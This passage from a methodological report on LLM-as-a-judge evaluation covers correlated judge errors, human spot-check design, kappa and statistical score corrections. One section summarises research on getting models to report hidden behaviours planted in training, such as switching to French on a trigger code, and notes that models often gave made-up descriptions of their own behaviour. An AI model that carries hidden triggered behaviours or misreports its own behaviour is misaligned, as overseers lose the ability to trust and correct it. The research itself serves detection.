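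Kohli then simulated a panel of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses. For each correct answer, Kohli counted how often each judge gave each label, separately for the three levels of human disagreement. The simulation drew each judge's vote independently at random from these frequencies and took the majority, 10,000 times per item. The last row of the table comes from RewardBench, a set of pairwise comparisons with known answers.

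| Dataset | Effective votes | Simulated independent panel | Actual panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the panel scored 22 points below the simulated panel and only 0.2 points above its own best member. On the other three datasets, it scored below its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, which would have happened on fewer than one item if the judges were independent. The simulation accounts only for difficulty that shows up as human disagreement, so part of the shortfall comes from items that are easy for people but hard for models.

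The nine judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items instead of 9.1%. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items on which the judges disagreed.

Kohli also calculated effective votes for people, using ten human labels drawn at random for each item, and got 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice the judges' figures. This comparison favours people because their own most common label defines the right answer, so they can never be wrong as a group, and because drawing labels at random hides any tendency of two particular people to make the same mistakes.

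More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised MNLI accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7%, and its best result, on AlphaNLI, closed 10.5% of the gap. Weights chosen to offset correlated errors closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. For six of the judges, removing that judge alone slightly improved the majority vote on MNLI.

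### Better than the average judge, seldom better than the best

These results look much worse for panels than those of Verga and colleagues and of Rouillard and colleagues, mainly because the studies use different standards of comparison. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points and roughly matched its best. Verga and colleagues' panel beat GPT-4, which was not a member, but like the medical panel, it barely improved on its own best judge.

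Other studies also find that panels gain little or nothing over the best single model. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right on 89.61% of items, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered multiple-choice legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

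Evaluators need human labels to find the best judge, which varies by task. In Kohli's study, it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Without labels, a panel is still the safer choice. With a few hundred labels, evaluators should test whether the best judge alone does as well as the panel at a fraction of the cost.

One apparent exception comes from Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, each with three prompts, whether product descriptions supported particular claims. The 21 combinations had an average error correlation of 0.36, which amounts to about 2.6 effective votes, yet their majority vote matched the final labels on 95.0% of products, more than any single combination did. But the test favoured the panel, because for 89% of the products the final label was one the majority had already endorsed, and people audited only 400 of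 those.

### Disputed labels and other tasks

Language inference items are a harsh test because people often dispute the answers. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22, fewer than half of the 100 people chose the official answer. If several judges choose a defensible minority reading, the calculation counts this as a shared error.

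Plain labelling mistakes have the same effect. Suppose nine judges err independently on 10% of pass-or-fail items, and 5% of the human labels are wrong. Every judge that is right about a mislabelled item is marked wrong, so the judges' measured errors have a correlation of 0.25. The nine judges would then appear to be worth three independent votes.

Disputed labels cannot explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli still found only 2.67 effective votes, and RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the lowest figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which eventually have a known outcome, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, the three models are worth 1.2 independent votes. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations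 of 0.1 to 0.3.

The broadest evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company, size and architecture. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel less independent.

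Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the key for grading the others. Each of these judges overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it sometimes marked their correct answers as wrong.

Shared errors also occur when judges apply a rubric to open-ended answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language-model judges with human ratings of essays, dialogues and other texts. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. The researchers note that errors in the human ratings, or a stricter standard shared by the judges, could also produce this pattern.

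The risk of trusting a unanimous verdict varies widely between tasks. The table adds results from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), in which four models each solved a problem instead of grading someone else's answer.

| Task | Models or judge set-ups | Unanimous verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Product claims (Scarinci and colleagues) | 21 | 100 of 100 audited |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems (Liu) | 4 | 99.5% |
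| MNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 90.9% |
| GPQA, graduate science (Liu) | 4 | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions (Liu) | 4 | 70.2% |

Models rarely give the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem, because there are many possible wrong answers. Multiple choice makes shared wrong answers more common, and Liu found that on GPQA the models also applied the same mistaken conventions. A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in only one way, so judges that are wrong about an answer always agree with each other. The reassuring result for mathematics may therefore not apply to judges that only pass or fail a solution.

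### Measuring the correlation

An auditor needs a random sample of items with human labels and a verdict from every judge. For each pair of judges, the auditor counts how often each is wrong and how often both are. If judge A is wrong on a share a of items, judge B on a share b, and both on a share c, the correlation of their errors is:

r = (c − a × b) ÷ √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 54 of 300 labelled answers (18%), and both are wrong on 27 of them (9%). Independent judges would both be wrong on about 10. The correlation between the two judges' errors is (0.09 − 0.0324) ÷ 0.1476 = 0.39. If every pair in a panel of three has this correlation, the panel is equivalent to 1.7 independent votes.

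It is best to repeat the calculation separately for correct and incorrect answers. The judges in the running example misgrade 10% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Even if they erred independently within each group, their errors over the whole sample would have a correlation of 0.07, only because incorrect answers are harder for all of them.

Kohli's estimate stabilized with 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong on about a third of items. A judge with a 5% error rate makes only about 10 mistakes in 200 items, too few to estimate how many it shares with other judges. With judges that accurate, an auditor would need well over 1,000 labels to observe as many mistakes as Kohli did.

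Raw agreement between judges needs no labels, but it cannot replace this calculation because mediocre judges that make nearly the same mistakes can agree as often as excellent, independent ones. Two independent judges that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of pass-or-fail items, mostly because both are right. Two judges that are each right 70% of the time also agree on 90.5% of items if their errors have a correlation of 0.77.

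### Ten runs of the same judge

Running one judge repeatedly is the extreme case of a correlated panel. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven open-weight models each checked answers to reasoning questions ten times, with some randomness in their replies. On the evenly balanced half of the benchmark, the correlation between a model's runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the most correlated judge under the standard prompt, the formula implies that doubling the runs to twenty would raise its equivalent from 1.116 to 1.123 independent ratings.

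Repeated runs can also bias error estimates made without labels. A latent class model treats the true labels as unknown and estimates the judge's error rates from the number of passes each item receives. The ordinary version assumes that runs are independent given the true label. A judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers should then pass a typical incorrect answer in about three runs out of ten. Real judges tend to pass some incorrect answers every time and reject the others every time. Under the independence assumption, such consistent verdicts imply an accurate judge. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, the model underestimated the total error rate (the false acceptance and false rejection rates added together), typically by 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

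Zhang and Martinez add one parameter for the correlation between runs, so that the chance of a pass can vary from item to item. Their model generally needs at least five runs per item. On the balanced half of the benchmark, its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-based value about 90% of the time, but they were 53 points wide on average. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25 points and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate was still 19 points too low after ten runs.

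### Finding more independent evidence

The usual remedy is to choose judges from different developers. In Liu's study, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 across families. At these correlations, four votes are equivalent to 1.32, 1.56 and 1.66 independent votes. In the product study, three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. Mixing families also limits favouritism, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found family-linked preferences in all four model families it tested.

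Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was only 0.047 higher for same-family pairs than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, which made them equivalent to 1.25 effective votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.16, equivalent to 1.72. The five least correlated of the nine judges provided 2.17 effective votes, almost as many as the full panel. Evaluators can therefore save money by using fewer judges, chosen for low measured correlation, provided each is accurate enough.

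Even a different kind of model may not add an independent opinion. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a judge that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no explanation. On Jev's most confident errors, the language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent.

Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion are more promising. Suppose a program that runs software tests is as accurate as the nine judges, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Counting it as a tenth equal vote would raise the panel's total from 2.18 independent opinions to 2.62, about twice the gain from the last four judges. Giving it 31% of the weight would raise the total to 3.18. Liu's coding experiment, which grouped programs by their outputs on the same inputs, gives this approach some support. When all the programs behaved alike,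 95.2% passed further tests, compared with 52.9% when they did not.

Checks written in code also make mistakes, and a poor one can be less accurate than an LLM judge. On the benchmark that Zhang and Martinez used, a rule-based program was only 67% accurate, mainly because it rejected correct answers written in a different form. For questions of fact, judges can consult a source or reference answer. The benchmark's creators report that withholding the reference answer lowered judges' accuracy by 5 to 18 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise recommends better models or grounding in sources over consensus. A misleading source could still lead every judge to the same error.

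Evaluators can also model the dependence between judges directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for magnets. If vⱼ is 1 when judge j passes an answer and 0 otherwise, the verdict depends on:

log-odds that the answer is correct = b + Σ aⱼvⱼ + Σ cⱼₖvⱼvₖ

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second has a term for each pair of judges, which adjusts the result when both pass the answer. If two judges often pass the same bad answers, their term is negative, and a pass from the second judge adds little to a pass from the first. When the dependence between judges is the same for correct and incorrect answers, the pair terms disappear and the method becomes a weighted vote with adjusted weights.

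The researchers tested both versions with six judges on three tasks, estimating the parameters without labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same dependence | Ising, dependence varies with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains of 7 or 8 points over a weighted vote are hard to reconcile with Kohli's view that no weighting scheme can overcome correlated judges, but Kohli tested only simpler rules, on different tasks. Effective votes measure the information in the panel's average, and the pattern of agreement among judges can contain more information than that. Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which every judge passes half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, but the judges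 vote together only when an answer is correct. A majority vote is then useless, but if the panel is large, the amount of agreement identifies the correct answers almost perfectly.

The full model has many parameters to estimate, 43 with six judges and 91 with nine. The results in the table used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task. The theory describes the best possible rule, which a program learning from limited data can only approximate. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the simpler model, then checking whether the estimates stay stable from different starting points and whether the resulting probabilities are accurate on a small labelled sample.

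## How should a human spot-check be run, and what does agreement with people prove?

A spot-check measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity directly, by comparing its verdicts with human labels. But it proves little if the reviewers are careless, misunderstand the task or have already seen the judge's verdicts.

### The procedure

Evaluators first write down what counts as correct and incorrect, with examples of borderline answers. The human reviewers and the LLM judge should use the same criteria; otherwise, they may disagree because their instructions differ. Trying the criteria on a few answers outside the sample can expose unclear wording before the real labelling begins.

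At least two reviewers should label each answer without consulting each other, and a third person should settle their disagreements. Suppose each reviewer mislabels 5% of pass-or-fail items. In a random sample of 200 answers, one reviewer would leave about 10 wrong labels. Two reviewers with independent errors would disagree on about 19 answers and both mislabel fewer than one, on average. At five minutes an answer, the second set of labels takes about 17 more hours, and settling the disagreements takes less than two. Reviewers who misread the criteria in the same way will agree on more wrong labels, so the third person should also check some answers on which they agree.

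The reviewers should not know the judge's verdict or which system wrote the answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), for example, three raters scored participants' work without knowing which model had produced it, its experimental condition or the judge's score. Evaluators should also keep every reviewer's original label, since labels changed after discussion cannot show how often reviewers agree independently.

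The last step is to record a confusion matrix, which counts each combination of human label and judge verdict, like the table for the running example's 10,000 answers. In a sample of 200 with the same proportions, the judge passes 108 of the 120 correct answers and 24 of the 80 incorrect ones (30%). It agrees with the reviewers on 164 answers (82%), but that figure alone doesn't show how often it passes incorrect answers. When an evaluation compares several systems, each needs its own matrix because the judge's error rates may differ between them.

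### When reviewers see the judge's verdict

Many teams show reviewers the judge's verdict and ask them to correct it. Dietz argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that this encourages rubber-stamping. People rely too heavily on the first answer they see and tend to accept it under time pressure. If the team then uses the corrections as examples to improve the judge, the judge learns from labels it has already influenced.

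Several experiments have measured this drift. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigning topics to transcripts chose the same labels as a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a larger test with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions. Workers who saw a model's suggestions followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. They were also more confident, but no faster. When the researchers used the assisted labels to score the same model, its measured performance rose significantly.

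Higher agreement can be a good sign, because good suggestions can correct people's own mistakes. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggested labels were more accurate than those who did not, and they corrected many of the wrong suggestions. The clearest evidence that suggestions do harm comes from cases where researchers know the suggestion is wrong.

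*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes such an experiment. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong advice on samples that were 60% dark. People without advice misclassified 4% of these samples, and people with advice misclassified 35%. A warning that the system could be wrong lowered the error rate only to 32%. In a second phase, the error rate on the same kind of sample was still 24% for people who had received advice without a warning, 15% for those who had received both, and 6% for those who had received no advice.

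A spot-check would be unreliable if reviewers drifted even moderately toward the judge's verdicts. The judge in the running example misgrades 36 of the 200 sampled answers. If reviewers who see its verdicts accept half of these mistakes, they will find only 18, and the judge's apparent agreement with people will rise from 82% to 91%.

Published validations differ in whether the people checking could see the automated verdict. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), people checked 272 results against the recorded automated verdict and agreed with it on 96% of them. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people graded 60 cases without seeing any automated verdict, and the automated judge agreed with one of them on 80% of cases and with the other on 73%. The tasks were too different to attribute the gap to blinding, but the 96% is weaker evidence of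 accuracy because seeing the verdicts may have influenced the people checking them.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for testing AI applications, keeps the convenience of suggestions by showing reviewers the judge's label, but requires them to choose a label from the rubric themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". This may not stop reviewers from following the judge, since most of the crowdworkers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues also had to select the labels themselves and still followed the suggestions.

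It is safer for reviewers to commit to a label before they see the judge's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to assess defendants' guilt with the help of a fictitious AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people received it before making their own judgement than after. Reviewers can therefore record a blind label and then read the judge's reasoning, which may reveal something they missed. But if they reconsider only the answers where they disagree with the judge, agreement can rise but not fall. They should therefore also reconsider some of the answers where they agree, and the evaluators should report agreement based on the blind labels.

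Dietz also sees problems with blind grading. People find it hard to reduce a long answer and a complex rubric to a single score, and two reviewers may interpret the rubric differently or overlook different details. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes an alternative in which experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain, and the model only checks whether each piece is there. This makes the criteria more concrete, but the model can still misread an answer, so evaluators would need blind human labels to measure how often it does.

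### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they kept their pass rates but assigned passes and fails at random. Suppose each rater passes 90% of items and they agree on 85%. By chance, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

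| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 165 | 15 |
| Rater A fails | 15 | 5 |

The table shows these raters' verdicts on 200 answers. Each rater fails 20 answers, but they have only five of these in common, compared with two expected by chance. If each rater passed half of the answers instead, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

When most items get the same verdict, a small difference in agreement can change kappa sharply. In the blind check for *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, the judge agreed with one person on 48 of the 60 cases and with the other on 44, but the kappas were 0.44 and 0.15. Both kappas are also imprecise because there were so few cases.

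Kappa can fall without the judge getting worse. The judge in the running example has a kappa of 0.62 when 60% of the answers are correct. If the same judge graded a system with 90% correct answers, its agreement with people would rise from 82% to 88%, but kappa would fall to 0.47, even though its sensitivity and specificity were unchanged. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. It is useful for detecting inflated agreement, but evaluators need the confusion matrix to interpret it.

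### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how much a judge's apparent quality depends on the choice of statistic and benchmark. They tested 21 models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. In every task, the judge chose between two answers. For MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, human experts had labelled which answer they preferred, whereas JudgeBench (350 pairs) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs) have known right answers.

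On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was between 0.79 and 0.85 for every judge, while kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. The gap between raw agreement and kappa ranged from about 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, and averaged 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, which explains only part of it on MT-Bench. They put chance agreement there at about one third, since the possible labels are A, B and tie. At that rate, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of 0.78, far above the reported values. The two statistics appear to cover different items, because raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap is about what chance would produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.956 implies a kappa of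 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90. Evaluators who publish both statistics should therefore calculate them on the same items.

The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. The table gives kappa and rank for five of the 21.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
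| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18th) | 0.289 (19th) | 0.616 (21st) |

Eleven judges moved at least four places in the rankings between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench. Some of these changes mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average. Llama's fall in kappa from 0.465 to 0.283 is more serious, and suggests that a judge can predict people's preferences fairly well and still be poor at recognizing correct answers.

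Two judges were highly repeatable but biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. But swapping the two answers changed 19% of Qwen's verdicts and 12% of Gemini's on MT-Bench, and 37% and 22% on JudgeBench. The judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, although Norman and colleagues tested this with only one rubric. They also switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so the same models may perform differently with full reasoning.

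Norman and colleagues propose a minimum validation protocol with five steps:

1. Report kappa, or a similar statistic, alongside raw agreement and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure how far the share of wins for the first position departs from one half.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with saved replies disabled, and measure its repeatability.
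4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that the position bias from step 2 is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks need no new labels because the benchmarks already have them, and they can rule out a bad judge early. They cannot replace a spot-check on the evaluators' own outputs, since the changes in ranking show how poorly results on one task predict results on another. The second and fifth steps apply only to judges that compare answers.

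### When reviewers disagree

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If one reviewer overlooked something, the adjudicator can correct the label. If the criteria were unclear, the evaluators should rewrite them, relabel the affected answers and run the judge again. This happens often enough to plan for. Dietz cites research on "criteria drift", in which people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they see. If both labels are defensible under clear criteria, choosing one as the standard would wrongly imply that the other is an error.

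Some practitioners use a single reviewer to avoid disagreement. Hamel Husain, a consultant on AI evaluation, recommends having one domain expert give each output a yes-or-no verdict with a written critique (summarized in Willison, 2024). One expert is more consistent than several, and the critiques help improve the judge's prompt. But the team cannot tell whether another expert would give the same verdicts. As a compromise, the expert can write the criteria and settle disputes while two other people label the sample.

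The rate of agreement between people also gives a baseline for the judge's results. If two trained reviewers have a kappa of 0.5 with each other, a judge with a kappa of 0.5 against each of them agrees with them about as well as another person would. For the comparison to be fair, both kinds of agreement have to be measured the same way. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. The researchers suggest that this was because they compared the judge with the average of three people's scores, which smooths out individual noise, but compared people with each other in pairs.

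If three reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a fourth reviewer of the same quality would also have a correlation of 0.5 with each of them, but 0.61 with their average. A judge that has a correlation of 0.61 with the average is therefore no better than another reviewer. Evaluators should either compare the judge with individual reviewers, or leave out one reviewer at a time and compare both that reviewer and the judge with the average of the rest.

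### Items with more than one defensible rating

A comment can be toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. If reviewers must choose one label, their choice depends partly on how they resolve the ambiguity, and an LLM judge may resolve it differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects the choice of judge.

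Suppose 100 reviewers rate a comment. Forty consider "toxic" the only reasonable label, 30 consider "not toxic" the only reasonable label, and 30 would accept either. If the last 30 all choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one, 60% of the labels are "not toxic". Suppose an LLM judge's assessments split in the same proportions, but it picks "toxic" whenever either label is acceptable. It would answer "toxic" 70% of the time. The standard comparison would count this as a disagreement, although the judge and the reviewers differ only in which label they pick when either is acceptable.

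Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable. Here, 70% of reviewers would include "toxic" and 60% "not toxic", and the judge's figures would be the same. The evaluators then choose the judge whose figures have the smallest average squared difference from the reviewers'. They can also decide how to treat doubtful cases. A children's website might remove anything a sizeable minority considers toxic, while a research archive might not.

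Forced choices do not contain enough information to recover the response sets. If all the reviewers choose "not toxic", they may all have been certain or all undecided. Guerdan and colleagues proved that the sets can be recovered only if the instructions specify how to label doubtful cases, for example with a "maybe" option for comments that fit both labels.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight judges, forced choices ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first for detecting toxicity and Mistral Small second to last. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Claude's decisions about what to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's.

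The researchers simulated the response sets from existing forced choices rather than collecting them from people. To do this, they assumed how often a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The losses grow as this assumed rate rises, so the results show that using forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge, but not how often this happens in practice.

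The simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues recommend is a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. If that is impossible, evaluators can ask for response sets, in which raters mark every label they consider reasonable. Evaluators who already have forced choices can collect both kinds of label for a small subset and use it to estimate how raters choose when several labels seem reasonable. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, comparing the full distribution of human labels with the judge's distribution is better than reducing each to a majority vote.

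### Checking the final labels

Many pipelines combine several judge decisions into one result, which can amplify small errors. Suppose a system gets five attempts at each task and succeeds if the judge accepts any of them. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of bad attempts looks accurate on individual attempts. But if its errors are independent, it will pass 23% of the tasks where all five attempts are bad.

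*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) introduces SAR, a method that makes a model describe hidden behaviour it learned in training, such as switching to French when a prompt contains a certain code. The paper compares SAR with an earlier method, Introspection Adapters (IA). One judge decided whether each description matched the true behaviour. A second sorted the descriptions that did not match, for example as made-up behaviour, and a third decided whether each matching description was broad or narrow. Kutsyk and Zieliński validated the final label of each response because the combined result could be wrong even when most of the individual decisions were right.

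The six raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. None saw the judge's verdict or which method had produced a description. The table shows the judges' kappa with each rater or group.

| Question | Responses | Author | Volunteers' majority | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Majority of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match the true behaviour? | 173 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
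| Is the behaviour made up? | 97 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Is the description broad or narrow? | 69 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

On the first question, the author and the two models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the judge (kappas of 0.64 to 0.66), which suggests that the judge made systematic errors. The judge found 80% of the matches that the human majority accepted, but the majority accepted only 64% of the matches the judge reported. The judge's reliability also varied by behaviour. Raters confirmed its positive verdicts in 25 of 28 votes on switching to French, but in only 3 of 29 votes on phrasing everything as a request for cooperation.

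The validation changed some of the paper's results more than others. According to the judges, IA made up behaviour in 59% of responses and SAR in 29%, a ratio of 2.0. Kutsyk and Zieliński adjusted these rates using all the raters' votes and got 59% and 35%, a ratio of 1.7. With the volunteers' votes alone, the ratio was 1.3. SAR had the lower rate in every version. The ranking of the two methods by correct descriptions held for six of the seven behaviours but reversed for the seventh. The least reliable result was a count of 420 broad descriptions for one behaviour, which fell to between 110 and 150.

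Even this check left parts of the pipeline untested. A response counts as made up only if the first judge finds no match and the second then labels it made up, but the adjustment covered only the second decision. The paper's main success rate counts a prompt as a success if any of five responses matches, while the adjusted rates cover only single responses. The volunteers also labelled only part of the sample, and two of the six raters were language models, which may make the same errors as the judges.

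In a simpler pipeline such as Inspect, evaluators should compare the reviewers' labels with the 1 or 0 that enters the average, not with the judge's written explanation. They will then count it as an error if the judge correctly rejects an answer but the code records a pass.

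## How can a small human-labelled sample correct a large automated score?

In the running example, the judge's score of 66% is 6 points too high. People can label 200 of the 10,000 answers without that bias, but such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. Evaluators can combine the judge's many verdicts with the few human labels in two main ways. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true score from the judge's score. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error from its score.

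### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The reported score equals sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ), where θ is the true accuracy. Solving this for θ gives the correction:

θ = (reported score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, this gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.6 = 60%, the true accuracy.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. The formula divides by Youden's J, so the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. With a J of 0.1, an error of 1 point in the reported score becomes 10 points in the corrected one. The formula can also produce impossible values. The judge in the running example would pass 30% of answers even if all of them were wrong, so a reported score of 25%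 would give a corrected accuracy of −8%.

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the spot-check sample, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval accounts for sampling error in three groups of answers: those graded only by the judge, those people labelled correct and those people labelled incorrect. It also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so that a small sample does not make the estimate look too certain. If 200 labels contain 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers, and the judge errs at its usual rates, the interval runs from 51% to 69%.

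Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with this judge, 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. It contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whether the system was poor or excellent. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy at which the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

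### Prediction-powered inference

A team led by the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos introduced prediction-powered inference, or PPI, in 2023. The evaluators run the judge on the labelled answers too, measure how far its average is from the human average, and subtract the difference:

corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled answers − (judge's average − human average on the labelled answers)

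Suppose the judge passes 132 of the 200 labelled answers (66%) and the reviewers pass 120 (60%). If the judge also passes 66% of the other 9,800 answers, the corrected score is 66 − (66 − 60) = 60%.

This method does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it also works for numerical ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored, a poor judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

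The tuned version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge. It starts from the human average and adjusts it by a weight λ:

corrected score = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

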